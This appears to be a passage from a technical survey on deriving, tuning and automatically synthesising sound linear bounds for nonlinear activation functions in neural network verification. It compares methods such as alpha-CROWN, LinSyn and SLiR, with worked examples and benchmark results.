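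| Product, tuned mixtures | −1.2942 | 1.0000 + 0.3808x | −1.2942 | 1.7616 |
| Direct, midpoint tangent | −0.0588 + 0.2600x | 1.0000 + 0.3808x | −0.8389 | 1.7616 |
| Direct, tangent at the minimum | −0.2785 | 1.0000 + 0.3808x | −0.2785 | 1.7616 |
| True range | – | – | −0.2785 | 1.7616 |

With tuned mixtures, the product bound loses no tightness on the upper side. Both upper planes equal the product at the corners (−3, 0.0474) and (2, 0.8808), which are actual pairs of x and σ(x). A suitable mixture cancels y and leaves exactly the chord. The lower planes equal the product at the other two corners, (−3, 0.8808) and (2, 0.0474), which x and σ(x) never reach together. Tuning tightens the lower bound but does not recover the dependence between x and σ(x). A direct bound keeps this dependence because it treats SiLU as a function of x alone.

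### Sine and the tent function

Some networks that represent images or three-dimensional scenes use sine as their activation. The cases for bounding sine depend on how many waves the interval covers. Shi and colleagues first test the chord and use it as a bound wherever it is sound. If sine is monotone on the interval and has at most one inflection point there, they treat it as S-shaped.

On longer intervals, the lower line is a tangent in one of the troughs. A binary search finds the tangent that passes through the left end of the curve and touches the first trough before its bottom. A second search finds the tangent that passes through the right end and touches the last trough after its bottom. The optimizer can move from one tangent to the other through the horizontal line at −1, which touches every trough at its lowest point. The interval [0, 10] contains only one trough, and the tangent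 point can lie between about 4.49 and 4.80, so the slope ranges from −0.217 to 0.087. The same procedure gives the upper line, with peaks in place of troughs.

Sine was much harder than GELU in their tests. On sine networks of the same three sizes, the tuned bounds without splitting verified 4, 2 and 4 out of 100 images, again taken from those on which plain CROWN had failed.

The tent function max(0, 1 − |p|) has no curved parts but is still tedious to bound. It is zero up to p = −1, rises to 1 at p = 0, falls back to zero at p = 1 and stays there. *STR-Cert* (Shao, Fesser and Kwiatkowska, 2024) certifies systems that read text in photographs, which use this function to interpolate between pixels when they straighten the image. The paper gives separate bounds according to which of the four pieces the interval [l, u] covers. If l is in [−1, 0) and u is in (0, 1], for example, the chord is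 the lower line and ap + 1 is a sound upper line for any a from −1 to 1. If the interval covers all four pieces, the lower line is zero and the permitted range of a shrinks to between −1/u and −1/l.

### Bounds on the slope of an activation

Sometimes the property to be proved concerns the network's gradient, the rates at which its output changes with each input. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues study such a case in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025). A control barrier function assigns a number to every state of a controlled machine, such as a cart balancing a pole. The machine can be kept safe if the number is negative in every unsafe state and, wherever it is not negative, some permitted control action keeps it from falling too fast. When a neural network computes the number, the number's rate of change depends on the network's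 gradient.

By the chain rule, the gradient is a product of weight matrices and the neurons' slopes σ′(z). The verifier therefore needs linear bounds on σ′ as well as σ, and then bounds on the products. For the sigmoid, σ′ is bell-shaped, concave between −1.317 and 1.317 and convex outside that interval.

Vertovec and colleagues give both lines the slope m of the chord of σ′. They then look for the points where σ′ itself has slope m. With t = σ(x), these are the solutions of the cubic equation

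2t³ − 3t² + t = m.

The curve's values at these points and at the two ends are enough to place the lines so that they just enclose it. On [−2, 3], the slope m is −0.012, the curve has this slope at x = 0.096, and the lines are approximately 0.081 − 0.012x and 0.251 − 0.012x.

On two benchmarks with networks of two 64-neuron layers, Vertovec and colleagues' method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal, a solver that reasons about the nonlinear formulas themselves, took 635 and 1,820 seconds. Much of the speedup probably comes from avoiding nonlinear reasoning and from checking many regions at once on a graphics processor. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the choice of lines.

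Constant bounds on the slope can also be enough, without linear bounds on σ′. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (Kern, Manino and colleagues, 2026) replaces GELU with a polynomial so that a network can run on encrypted data, and then bounds how far the new network's outputs can differ from the original's. If two inputs to GELU differ by Δ, between −0.1 and 0.1, the outputs differ by 0.5Δ, give or take 0.063, because GELU's slope stays between −0.129 and 1.129. The verifier then widens this band by the polynomial's approximation error.

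### What the work buys and what it costs

Deriving bounds by hand for one function can reveal facts that a general procedure may miss. For example, computing GELU's chord takes only two evaluations of the function. The derivation also identifies every sound tangent, so an optimizer can choose any tangent within known limits without rechecking soundness at each step.

Kern, Manino and colleagues report that GELU relaxations took significantly longer to compute than ReLU relaxations in auto_LiRPA, the software library they used to find neuron ranges.

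The larger drawback is that an expert must derive the bounds again for each new function. Shi and colleagues had to extend CROWN to GELU themselves before they could use it as a baseline, and PRIMA, another verifier in their comparison, supports neither sine nor GELU. Vertovec and colleagues provide slope bounds for ReLU, leaky ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. Adding GELU would require another case analysis, because its slope has inflection points at −2, 0 and 2.

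Long lists of cases also make mistakes more likely. The appendix to *STR-Cert* swaps the upper and lower lines in the two cases where the tent reduces to a ReLU, although the main text correctly refers the reader to the ReLU rule. Vertovec and colleagues print the tangent at l as the lower line for tanh on every interval that crosses zero. On [−0.5, 2] that line reaches 1.50 at the right end, where tanh is 0.96. The chord is sound there, and the slope test for S-shaped functions would have selected it. These may be errors only in print, but all of Vertovec and colleagues' experiments use tanh, so wherever such intervals arise, their certificates depend on the code using a different formula from the printed one.

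## Choosing lines for the network's output instead of the neuron

On most intervals the sigmoid has many sound tangents, and the rules for single neurons choose one using only l and u. Other verifiers treat each touching point as a variable, compute the bound on the network's output, and adjust the points to tighten that bound. They may therefore use a line that encloses more area if it gives a tighter output bound.

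The argument for this view comes from how back-substitution uses the lines. For any one output bound, the sign rule selects only one of a neuron's two lines, so the tightness of the other doesn't affect that calculation. The last step sets every network input to one of its limits. For a neuron in the first layer, this fixes z at a single value, and only the line's height at that value affects the bound, whereas area depends on the whole interval.

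### Which tangents are sound

When l < 0 < u and the chord is not a sound upper line, a tangent at a point d ≥ 0 is sound exactly when d is at least d\*, the point where CROWN's upper line touches the curve. The upper line can therefore touch the curve anywhere from d\* to u. Tangents beyond u are also sound, but they lie above the tangent at u on the whole interval, so the search can ignore them. By symmetry, the lower line can touch the curve anywhere from l to the negative point whose tangent passes through the right end.

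On [−2, 3], the upper line can touch the curve anywhere from 0.917 to 3, and its slope falls from 0.2041 to 0.0452 over that range. The lower line can touch it anywhere from −2 to −1.264, and its slope rises from 0.1050 to 0.1717. Several fixed rules each give one tangent point in each range. CROWN's tangent points are at one end of each range, and those of Zhang, Wu and colleagues are at the other. Liu and colleagues' parallel tangents, at ±1.317, lie in between.

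Where the chord is sound, it is already the tightest line on its side, so there is nothing to tune.

### The search

The procedure for a lower bound on one output is:

1. Compute each neuron's input interval and, from it, the sound range of touching points.
2. Start from any touching points in these ranges, such as the midpoints where they are sound.
3. Run back-substitution to get the output bound.
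4. Compute the gradient of this bound with respect to all touching points, using the same automatic differentiation that trains networks.
5. Move each touching point a small step in the direction that raises the bound. If it leaves its range, put it back at the nearest limit.
6. Repeat from step 3.

Step 3 has to redo the sign test each time, because new slopes in later layers can change the sign of an earlier neuron's coefficient.

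### A two-neuron example

Let x range over [−4, 1], and let the output be y = h₁ − h₂, with h₁ = σ(x) and h₂ = σ(x/2). We want a lower bound on y.

The coefficient of h₂ is negative, so we substitute its upper line. The chord is a sound upper bound over h₂'s input range, [−2, 0.5], and gives h₂ ≤ 0.5218 + 0.1007x. The coefficient of h₁ is positive, so we substitute its lower line, which can be the tangent at any d between −4 and −0.488.

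The midpoint tangent, at d = −1.5, gives y ≥ −0.1157 + 0.0485x. The minimum of this bound is −0.310, at x = −4, where the tangent is 0.208 below the sigmoid. As long as the minimum stays at x = −4, it changes with d at the rate σ″(d)(−4 − d), which is −0.237 at the midpoint, so moving the touching point left raises it. The table shows four steps, each equal to the gradient.

| Step | Touching point d | Slope of the tangent | Worst x | Lower bound on y |
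|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1.500 | 0.1491 | −4 | −0.310 |
| 1 | −1.737 | 0.1273 | −4 | −0.258 |
| 2 | −1.939 | 0.1100 | −4 | −0.220 |
| 3 | −2.108 | 0.0966 | 1 | −0.214 |
| 4 | −1.873 | 0.1154 | −4 | −0.232 |
| Best possible | −2.055 | 0.1007 | any | −0.201 |

Step 3 overshoots slightly, so the worst case jumps to x = 1, the gradient changes sign, and step 4 makes the bound worse. Shorter steps would converge to −2.055, where the tangent and the chord have the same slope in x, so the x-terms cancel.

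The true minimum of y is −0.150. The midpoint tangent gives a lower bound 0.160 below this, while the best tangent gives one only 0.051 below, although it encloses 7 per cent more area. The best tangent's bound equals the one that the full envelopes of both neurons would give. The remaining error comes from the chord above h₂, which no other sound line can improve on.

### From Fastened CROWN to α-CROWN

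In *Fastened CROWN*, Lyu, Ko and colleagues (2019) worked out these ranges for sigmoid and tanh and searched them using gradients. They also let the lines differ from one calculation to the next. For example, when the verifier computes the input interval of a neuron in layer five, it can use lines in layers one to four that suit that neuron, then use different lines for another neuron in the same layer.

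With this freedom, a tighter line can give a looser output bound, as Lyu and colleagues observed in practice. A line is "tighter" only over the interval [l, u], and back-substitution does not enforce that interval. If the verifier found l and u with one set of lines and then substitutes another, the calculation can implicitly let z go beyond u, where the order of two lines may be reversed. Lyu and colleagues prove that this cannot happen if the verifier uses the same lines throughout. Parallel lines never change order, so for a given slope the tightest intercept is always the best, and the search needs only one number per line.

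On image classifiers with 2,048 neurons per layer, the search raised the average certified radius of sigmoid networks by 18 to 38 per cent over CROWN. For ReLU networks of the same sizes, the change ranged from a loss of 0.6 per cent to a gain of 17 per cent. Part of the sigmoid gain is probably due to CROWN's poor initial choice of lines. In the two-neuron example, CROWN's endpoint tangent gives a bound of −0.567, and switching to the midpoint tangent achieves 70 per cent of the possible improvement.

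Lyu and colleagues also compared the search with a linear programming solver that had up to three lines on each side of every sigmoid. On a network with 20 layers of 20 neurons, the search certified an average radius of 0.0166 in 45 seconds per image, while the solver certified 0.0153 in 1,860 seconds. On another sigmoid network, the solver's radius was 23 per cent below CROWN's, although extra lines cannot reduce the radius if the solver is exact. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the solver may not have converged, or that the random choice of images affected the averages. Small differences in radius are therefore weak evidence that one method certifies more than the other, but the search was much faster.

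Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced α-CROWN in *Fast and Complete*. It runs such a search on graphics processors. They found that it can give tighter bounds than a linear programming solver, even with one line per side. The solver must take the neurons' input intervals as fixed, but in α-CROWN these intervals also depend on the tunable parameters. Better lines in early layers narrow the intervals in later layers, which allows better lines there too.

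Xu and colleagues derive the method only for ReLU slopes but state that it extends to other activations. For S-shaped functions, the tunable parameter is the touching point. Shi and colleagues credit this to both papers and treat it as an existing part of α,β-CROWN. Their tests on handwritten digits show how much tuning adds to plain CROWN when the verifier does not split. They ran each network on the first 100 test images, without selecting for difficulty. The last column gives the number of images on which an attack found no counterexample.

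| Network | Fixed lines | Tuned lines | Survived the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 6 layers of 100 | 53 | 62 | 93 |
| Sigmoid, 6 layers of 200 | 63 | 81 | 99 |
| Sigmoid, 9 layers of 100 | 49 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid, convolutional | 65 | 84 | 97 |
| Tanh, 6 layers of 100 | 18 | 65 | 94 |
| Tanh, 6 layers of 200 | 24 | 72 | 97 |
| Tanh, 9 layers of 100 | 44 | 58 | 96 |
| Tanh, convolutional | 55 | 69 | 98 |

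Tuning helped on all eight networks, and on two of the tanh networks it at least tripled the number of proofs.

### The slope as the variable

Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, make the slope s the variable and compute the intercept a from it. The touching point z is the one that Liu and colleagues computed for their parallel tangents, written in another form:

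z = ±arccosh(1/(2s) − 1), a = σ(z) − sz,

with the plus sign for an upper line and the minus sign for a lower one. The search then adjusts only s, between limits computed beforehand. Chevalier and colleagues call the method α-sig.

They write that no earlier relaxation of the sigmoid was both explicitly tunable and maximally tight. This seems to conflict with Fastened CROWN, which describes the same tangents by their touching points. Their method is new in that it tunes the slope itself through a closed formula and computes the slope limits quickly.

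When the chord is the upper line, its intercept must be computed from the endpoints. On [−4, 1], the formula would instead give the intercept of the parallel tangent, which is 0.604 rather than 0.588. The paper's printed test for this case omits the sigmoid at both endpoints, so it would require a slope of at least 1 and never select the chord. The correct test is the slope test given earlier for S-shaped functions.

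Chevalier and colleagues compared α-sig with α-CROWN on random, untrained networks with four sigmoid layers. Each method used 300 gradient steps to find a lower bound on the sum of the network's outputs for inputs between −1 and 1. In one experiment the five networks of each size had progressively smaller weights, and in the other all five had large weights. Positive percentages mean α-sig gave the tighter bound.

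| Neurons per layer | Shrinking weights | Large weights | α-CROWN time | α-sig time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −31.8% to +8.0% | −33.0% to +17.9% | 37.4 s | 0.10 s |
| 10 | −28.1% to +14.6% | −2.7% to +28.1% | 37.8 s | 0.11 s |
| 50 | −9.6% to +0.8% | +0.5% to +1.3% | 38.3 s | 0.17 s |
| 100 | −1.6% to +0.4% | +0.5% to +0.7% | 37.9 s | 0.40 s |
| 500 | +0.03% to +1.1% | about +1.0% | 53.4 s | 2.65 s |
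| 1,000 | +0.1% to +0.8% | +0.1% to +0.2% | 82.9 s | 9.98 s |

α-sig and α-CROWN perform almost equally well on wide networks. With 100 neurons per layer and large weights, interval arithmetic can give a neuron an input interval about 200 wide. Every useful line over such an interval is almost flat, so tuning can change little. α-CROWN does better on small networks with small weights. Chevalier and colleagues attribute this to its tighter input intervals; the ones used for α-sig came from interval arithmetic.

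α-CROWN took about 38 seconds whether a layer had 5 neurons or 100, so most of that time is probably fixed overhead. The 8-fold speedup on the largest networks is therefore more informative than the 360-fold speedup on the smallest.

Later, *Automated design of linear bounding functions for sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2024) used an automated parameter search to choose the touching points, and Kern and colleagues extended slope tuning to activation functions in general.

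### Costs, local optima and reuse

Tuning replaces one back-substitution with dozens or hundreds, each followed by a gradient computation. It can also use too much memory if every neuron has its own set of lines for the earlier layers. In a network with six hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, the last hidden layer alone would need 2,048 × 10,240 parameters, or about 21 million, for one bound per neuron. The *Bound Options* page for auto_LiRPA, the library behind α-CROWN, lists an option for neurons in the same layer to share parameters, which loosens the bounds slightly. By default, the library tunes only the last layer's bounds, which saves time but gives up the narrower intermediate intervals that let α-CROWN beat a solver.

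The search may also miss the best lines. With one hidden layer and slopes as variables, the lower bound is a concave function, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck in a poor local maximum. With more layers, the slopes of different layers multiply each other, and Lyu and colleagues prove that the problem is generally non-convex. Chevalier and colleagues report smooth convergence to what appears to be a global maximum, but do not prove that it is one.

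Tuned lines are also specific to the property they were tuned for. In the two-neuron example, the best touching point for bounding y is −2.055. For a lower bound on h₁ alone, the best is −4, which gives the exact minimum of 0.018, while −2.055 gives −0.082. Using −4 to bound y would give −0.516, which is worse than the bound from the midpoint. A classifier with ten classes needs nine comparisons, and each may need its own search.

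Supporters of tuning reply that every step of the search gives a sound bound, so the verifier can stop at any time. If the search gets stuck at a poor local maximum, the bound is looser but still sound. To prove y ≥ −0.25 in the example, the verifier could stop after step 2. auto_LiRPA can stop as soon as the bound passes a chosen threshold, and by default it keeps the best result so far, so a bad step like step 4 doesn't worsen the result.

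This reply assumes that the limits of the search range are sound. Chevalier and colleagues find the steepest allowed slope by repeatedly fitting a parabola to the curve, which converges quickly but can approach the limit from either side. On [−2, 3], starting from z = 2, the first two rounds give touching points of 0.731 and 0.930 for the upper line. The true limit is 0.917, so a program that stopped after one round would allow unsound lines. To prevent this, the program can check whether the tangent falls below the curve at the left end of the interval and, if it does, move the limit to the right.

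## Deriving bounds automatically from a function's definition

For each tunable family of lines described so far, an expert had to work out where the tangents to one function are sound. Other researchers argue that a verifier should need only the function's formula and the input interval. The designer of a new activation function could then verify networks that use it without deriving bounds by hand.

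Every method of this kind has to do two things: propose a line and make it sound. A poor proposal only costs tightness, so the difficulty lies in soundness. Suppose the proposed upper line for a function f has slope m. The lowest sound line with that slope is mx + b(m), where

b(m) = max of f(x) − mx over all x in [l, u].

A program that can compute the maximum, or overestimate it slightly, can turn any slope into a sound upper line. Sampling alone is not enough, because it can miss the true maximum. A lower line uses the minimum instead.

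### LinSyn: a linear program and a solver

Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, describe what they believe is the first method to produce tight linear bounds for arbitrary activation functions. It finds an upper line in four steps:

1. Evaluate the function at evenly spaced points in the interval.
2. Solve a linear program for the line that encloses the least area while staying on or above the function at those points.
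3. Use a local optimizer to estimate how far the curve rises above the line between the points, and raise the line by that amount plus about a millionth.
4. Ask dReal, the solver for nonlinear formulas mentioned earlier, to prove that the line is sound on the whole interval. If the proof fails, raise the line by another millionth and try again.

The paper's example is the sigmoid on [−1, 3.5], with samples at −1, 0.25, 1.5 and 2.75. The linear program's solution is the line through the two middle samples, 0.5111 + 0.2043x. (The paper prints 0.649 + 0.104x, but this line is 0.013 below the sigmoid at x = 1.5, which violates the program's constraint at that sample.) Between the two middle samples, the sigmoid rises up to 0.016 above the solution, so step 3 raises the line to 0.5271 + 0.2043x. The raised line encloses 8 per cent more area than the best upper line, which is the tangent at the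 midpoint. More samples would reduce the difference.

To check the line, dReal uses interval arithmetic to bound the gap between the line and the curve. If it cannot show that the gap is positive over the whole interval, it splits the interval and checks each part. It works to a small tolerance, which is one reason for the extra margin in step 3. Errors by the local optimizer do not affect soundness, because LinSyn returns a line only after dReal has proved that it is a valid bound.

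The same steps work for functions of several inputs, with planes in place of lines. Paulsen and Wang used this for LSTMs, recurrent networks that compute products such as x·sigmoid(y).

On convolutional networks for handwritten digits, LinSyn certified more inputs than auto_LiRPA, which at that time bounded the parts of GELU and SiLU separately. With SiLU, LinSyn certified 76 per cent of inputs and auto_LiRPA certified 34 per cent. With GELU, the figures were 72 per cent and 1 per cent.

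On a standard LSTM for movie reviews, LinSyn certified 91 per cent and auto_LiRPA 93. Paulsen and Wang point out that x and y are separate variables there, so bounding the product in parts loses no dependence between them. When they used the function 1 − exp(−exp(x)), known as LogLog, in the LSTM, LinSyn certified 82 per cent and auto_LiRPA 16, probably because auto_LiRPA had to break LogLog itself into parts.

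LinSyn usually takes less than a hundredth of a second per pair of bounds, but the digit networks have 2,608 neurons, and each needs a pair for every image. Its runs on these networks took 13 to 14 minutes, while auto_LiRPA took 15 seconds to 6 minutes. The greater limitation is that each proof covers one line on one interval, so a search that changes the slope would need a new proof at every step.

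### Example-guided synthesis: bounds learned in advance

In a second method, also from 2022, Paulsen and Wang did most of the computation before verification. As Kern and colleagues describe it, this example-guided method divides the possible pairs (l, u) into cells, such as all intervals with l between −9 and −8 and u between −1 and 0. For each cell it stores a type of line, a learned rule that predicts the touching point, and a shift large enough to make the resulting line sound for every interval in the cell. At run time, the verifier only looks up the cell, builds the line and applies the shift.

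The shift has to cover the worst interval in the cell, so it can be much too large for the others. Suppose a cell contains the sigmoid intervals with u = 3 and l between −3 and −2, and the predicted touching point is always 0.917. On [−2, 3], the tangent at this point is the endpoint tangent, which is sound without a shift. On [−3, 3], the same tangent is 0.132 below the sigmoid at the left end, so the method would raise the line by 0.132 on every interval in the cell, including [−2, 3].

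Kern and colleagues found such cases for Mish, the function x·tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)). Some occurred because the cell was too coarse, and others because the predicted touching point was poor. The published version covers only inputs between −10 and 10. Outside that range it bounds the function in parts, which usually gives much looser bounds.

### SOL: correcting the samples with a limit on steepness

Another way to make sampled bounds sound is to use the function's Lipschitz constant, which limits how steep it can be. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L|x − y| for all x and y. *Optimization techniques for modeling with piecewise-linear functions* (2025) gives the general rule that if every point of a region is within distance r of a sample, the largest difference between two functions on the region is at most the largest difference at the samples plus r times the sum of the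 functions' Lipschitz constants.

This is easy to compute but can be very loose. In the LinSyn example, the sigmoid's constant is 0.25 and the line's is 0.2043, which add up to about 0.454. The right end of the interval is 0.75 from the nearest sample, so the rule would raise the line by 0.454 × 0.75 = 0.341, about twenty times more than necessary. Reducing the correction to 0.001 would take about a thousand evenly spaced samples.

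Sampling more densely where the maximum might lie avoids much of this computation. SOL, which Biktairov and Deshmukh published in 2023, combines sampling and linear programming with Lipschitz-based optimization. According to Kern and colleagues, its lines are close to optimal, but like LinSyn it produces only one line on each side, with no free parameter for a later search to tune.

### SLiR: choose the slope, then compute the offset

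Kern and colleagues designed SLiR, released in June 2026, to make automatic bounds tunable. SLiR finds the slope m by gradient search and computes the offset b(m) from it. Every slope gives a sound line, so the search needs no soundness check after each step.

For a differentiable function f, f(x) − mx can reach its maximum or minimum on [l, u] only at l, at u, or at a point where the slope of f equals m. If a formula gives those points, the program evaluates f(x) − mx at each of them and at l and u, then uses the largest value as the intercept of the upper line and the smallest as the intercept of the lower line.

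For the sigmoid, these are the points where Liu and colleagues' parallel tangents touch the curve. The table shows the calculation on [−2, 3] for two slopes. With m = 0.15 the touching points are ±1.491, and with m = 0.22 they are ±0.723.

| Point | σ(x) − 0.15x | σ(x) − 0.22x |
|---|---|---|
| Left end, −2 | 0.4192 | 0.5592 |
| Negative touching point | 0.4074 | 0.4858 |
| Positive touching point | 0.5926 | 0.5142 |
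| Right end, 3 | 0.5026 | 0.2926 |

For m = 0.15, the upper line is 0.5926 + 0.15x and the lower line is 0.4074 + 0.15x. For m = 0.22, the tangent at x = 0.723 would be unsound as an upper bound because it falls below the sigmoid at x = −2. SLiR also includes this left endpoint in its calculation, which gives a sound line with offset 0.5592.

For tanh, the slope is 1 − tanh²(x). Setting this equal to m gives tanh(x) = ±√(1 − m), so

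x = ±artanh(√(1 − m)), where artanh(t) = ½ ln((1 + t)/(1 − t)).

The main text of Kern and colleagues' paper has arctan here instead of artanh, apparently by mistake, since the appendix derivation uses the correct inverse. On [−1, 2] with m = 0.5, artanh gives x = 0.881 and an offset of 0.2664. With the printed arctan, x would be 0.615 and the offset 0.2402, so the upper line would cut through the curve.

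Sine has many points with the same slope, but the program needs to check only one interior point for each line unless m = 0. If m is positive, the peaks of sin(x) − mx get lower from left to right, as do the troughs, so only the first peak in the interval can be the maximum and only the last trough can be the minimum. This check replaces the two binary searches in Shi and colleagues' hand-derived rule.

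### When no formula gives the touching points

The slopes of GELU and SiLU mix x with exponentials, so the equation f′(x) = m has no simple solution. SLiR then replaces the function with straight pieces that enclose it:

1. Take the range that covers the input intervals of all neurons in a layer, and divide it into pieces on which the chord is within about 0.0001 of the curve.
2. On each piece, raise the chord until it is provably above the curve, and lower a copy until it is provably below.
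3. For any slope m, find the maximum of the raised pieces minus mx. Each piece is straight, so its maximum is at one of its ends.

Steps 1 and 2 run once, before the search for slopes. Step 3 runs each time the slope changes, but needs only a few simple evaluations per piece. Step 1 can use ordinary numerical routines without guarantees, because step 2 restores soundness. The raised pieces may not meet at their ends, but this does not matter because each one is above the curve on its own part of the range.

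### The Piyavskii search

Step 2 requires a guaranteed upper bound on the maximum of g(x) = f(x) − γx, where γ is the slope of the chord. SLiR computes it with a method that Piyavskii published in 1972. If g has Lipschitz constant L, then between two neighboring sampled points it cannot rise above the line with slope L through the left point or the line with slope −L through the right point. These lines meet at a peak, and the highest peak across all the intervals is an upper bound on g. SLiR repeatedly evaluates g at the x-coordinate of the highest peak, which replaces that peak with two lower ones.

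The height of the highest peak is always a sound upper bound, so the program can stop at any time. SLiR starts with 100 points and stops when the peak is within 0.0001 of the function, or after 1,000 rounds.

The function sigmoid(x) − 0.2x on [0, 2], from the first worked example, illustrates this method. The Lipschitz constants of the sigmoid and the line are 0.25 and 0.2, so the usual constant for their difference is the sum, 0.45. With the function evaluated only at the two endpoints, the upper bound peaks at x = 0.979 with height 0.940. Evaluating the function at that point lowers the bound to 0.736. The true maximum is 0.531.

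Kern and colleagues improve on this by applying the Lipschitz limit to the sigmoid alone and then subtracting 0.2x exactly. The sigmoid can rise by at most 0.25 per unit, so the difference can rise by at most 0.05 per unit instead of 0.45. The first peak then has height 0.588. They also allow a different Lipschitz constant on each part of the range, which helps where a curve is flatter.

The user must still supply these constants, and if one is too small, the bounds may be unsound. For GELU, the smallest constant valid for the whole function is about 1.129, the function's steepest slope. Finding such a constant is much easier than deriving every sound tangent, but it requires information beyond the formula.

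### Limiting the slopes

Every slope gives a sound line, but some slopes are never useful. On [−2, 3], the upper line with slope 0.22 and the endpoint tangent with slope 0.2041 both meet the sigmoid at −2, but the tangent is lower everywhere to the right.

SLiR avoids such slopes by using the upper convex hull (also called the concave envelope). Kern and colleagues prove that for any upper line steeper than the steepest part of the hull, there is a better line with the hull's steepest slope. A similar result holds for the shallowest part. On [−2, 3] the useful slopes therefore run from 0.0452 to 0.2041, the same range that the sound tangents gave in the previous section.

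SLiR estimates the hull from sampled points, so its limits may be slightly wrong. Unlike in Chevalier and colleagues' method, this affects only tightness, because SLiR computes a sound offset for whatever slope it uses. To keep the search inside the limits, it writes the slope as

m = m_min + (m_max − m_min)·sigmoid(θ)

and adjusts θ, which can be any real number.

Both measures helped more than the improvements to the Piyavskii search. On six digit networks with 100 images each, the complete method certified 360 images, compared with 356 using a plain Piyavskii search. The total fell to 340 when Kern and colleagues let the slope range over every slope the curve takes on the interval, and to 346 when they tuned the slope directly instead of through θ.

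### How many images SLiR certified

Kern and colleagues tested SLiR on convolutional networks from Paulsen and Wang's example-guided work. Each comparison used 100 images and skipped those that the network misclassified. They also ran a PGD attack, which changes an image in small steps to make the network misclassify it. An image can't be certified if the attack succeeds, so the number of remaining images is the most that any verifier could certify.

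The table gives the number of certified images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, when each pixel can change by up to 8/255. AtanSq is arctan(x)² − x and LiSHT is x·tanh(x). The SOL figures come from SOL's own paper. A dash means that the tool did not support the function or, for α-CROWN on LogLog, that the computation failed.

| Function | Ceiling | SOL | LinSyn | Example-guided | α-CROWN, tuned | SLiR before tuning | SLiR, tuned |
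|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtanSq | 88 | – | – | 16 | 3 | 18 | 25 |
| GELU | 92 | 73 | 72 | 70 | 70 | 72 | 75 |
| LiSHT | 95 | – | – | 11 | 9 | 81 | 86 |
| LogLog | 85 | 24 | 23 | – | – | 23 | 32 |
| Mish | 92 | – | – | 28 | 6 | 63 | 66 |
| SiLU | 86 | 76 | 76 | 74 | 47 | 76 | 76 |

Kern and colleagues report in their abstract that SLiR verifies "up to 7.8×" more properties than state-of-the-art methods. They do not show the calculation, but the figure matches their LiSHT result, where SLiR certified 86 images and the example-guided method certified 11, so it is the best result on one network. For GELU, SLiR certified only two more images than SOL, and for SiLU it tied with SOL and LinSyn.

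The large gaps between SLiR and α-CROWN are probably weak evidence that automatic bounds are better than hand-derived ones. α-CROWN has a hand-derived rule for GELU, but when a function has no such rule, it bounds the function's parts separately. For LiSHT, this loses the dependence between x and tanh(x), so the comparison of 86 with 9 mainly reflects the difference between bounding a function whole and bounding it in parts.

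GELU is a better test, and the difference there was 75 to 70. Shi and colleagues' rule already covers all useful tangents when the interval crosses zero, so much of the difference may come from where the search starts. Kern and colleagues show intervals where α-CROWN's initial lines for GELU and tanh enclose much more area than SLiR's.

Their results for sigmoid and tanh also suggest this. On a sigmoid network and a tanh network, each with six layers of 500 neurons, SLiR with exact touching points certified 29 and 16 images respectively before tuning, while α-CROWN certified 27 and 10. After tuning, both methods certified 33 images on the sigmoid network, and on the tanh network SLiR certified 21 and α-CROWN certified 20.

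On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the allowed change was 1/255. With GELU, SLiR certified 21 images after tuning, SOL certified 20 and α-CROWN certified 14. With SiLU, the counts were 23, 24 and 5, respectively. With LiSHT, neither SLiR nor α-CROWN certified any image, although the attack had failed on 56. Tuning added at most two images for any function. Kern and colleagues suggest that the neurons' input intervals may be narrower on these networks, which would leave less room to choose a slope.

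### What SLiR costs in time

SLiR is slow to start because it builds the straight pieces and searches for good initial slopes. On the digit networks, it took between 5 and 16 minutes per function before tuning, while α-CROWN took less than a minute. With tuning, SLiR took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long as α-CROWN for AtanSq, GELU, LiSHT and SiLU. SLiR was faster for Mish, taking 6,213 seconds compared with 16,172 for α-CROWN, because α-CROWN breaks Mish into many elementary steps, each of which deepens the network.

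Tuning sometimes takes longer without certifying more images. For SiLU on digits, SLiR certified 76 images in 567 seconds without tuning and the same number in 5,860 seconds with it. The example-guided method certified 74 in 115 seconds. For LogLog, however, tuning raised SLiR's count from 23 to 32, and no other method exceeded 24.

A formula for the touching points also saves time. On the tanh network, SLiR took 4,953 seconds with exact touching points and 11,364 with straight pieces, and certified 21 images either way.

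### Rules proposed by language models

LinSyn, SOL and SLiR compute lines for particular intervals while the verifier runs. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) instead uses a language model to write a general rule, as a human expert would. The rule gives the lines in terms of l and u, so one proof can cover every interval, and applying the rule later takes little computation.

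The prompt describes the function, the kind of bounds DeepPoly uses, and a small programming language for writing bounding rules, and it includes two examples. The model returns several candidate rules, and a program checks their syntax and types. If a rule contains an error, a second model tries to repair it. A checker called ProveSound, built on the logic solver Z3, then either proves the rule sound or returns an interval on which the rule fails.

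If every candidate fails, the system scores how badly each one violates soundness at sampled points. It adds the best candidate and its counterexamples to the next prompt. The score only guides the search, and the checker determines whether a rule is accepted.

Gu and colleagues illustrate the loop with HardSigmoid, which is 0 up to x = −3, rises linearly to 1 at x = 3 and stays there. For intervals that contain both kinks, one model proposed the chord as both the upper and the lower line. On [−4, 4] the chord is x/8 + 1/2, which is 0.125 below the function at x = 3 and 0.125 above it at x = −3, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The counterexamples and the score went into the next prompt, and the model eventually found a sound rule.

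They also prove that the search ends with a sound rule after a finite number of steps. The proof assumes that each successful step lowers the score by at least a fixed amount, but a language model is not guaranteed to keep finding such steps. In practice, the system stops after a set number of attempts.

The functions tested include ReLU, HardTanh, HardSigmoid, HardSwish, ELU, GELU and the sigmoid. For HardSigmoid, GPT-5 found a sound rule without counterexamples, while GPT-4o needed several rounds. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed substantially more feedback and repair. These are the best results from repeated runs, so a typical run may need more attempts.

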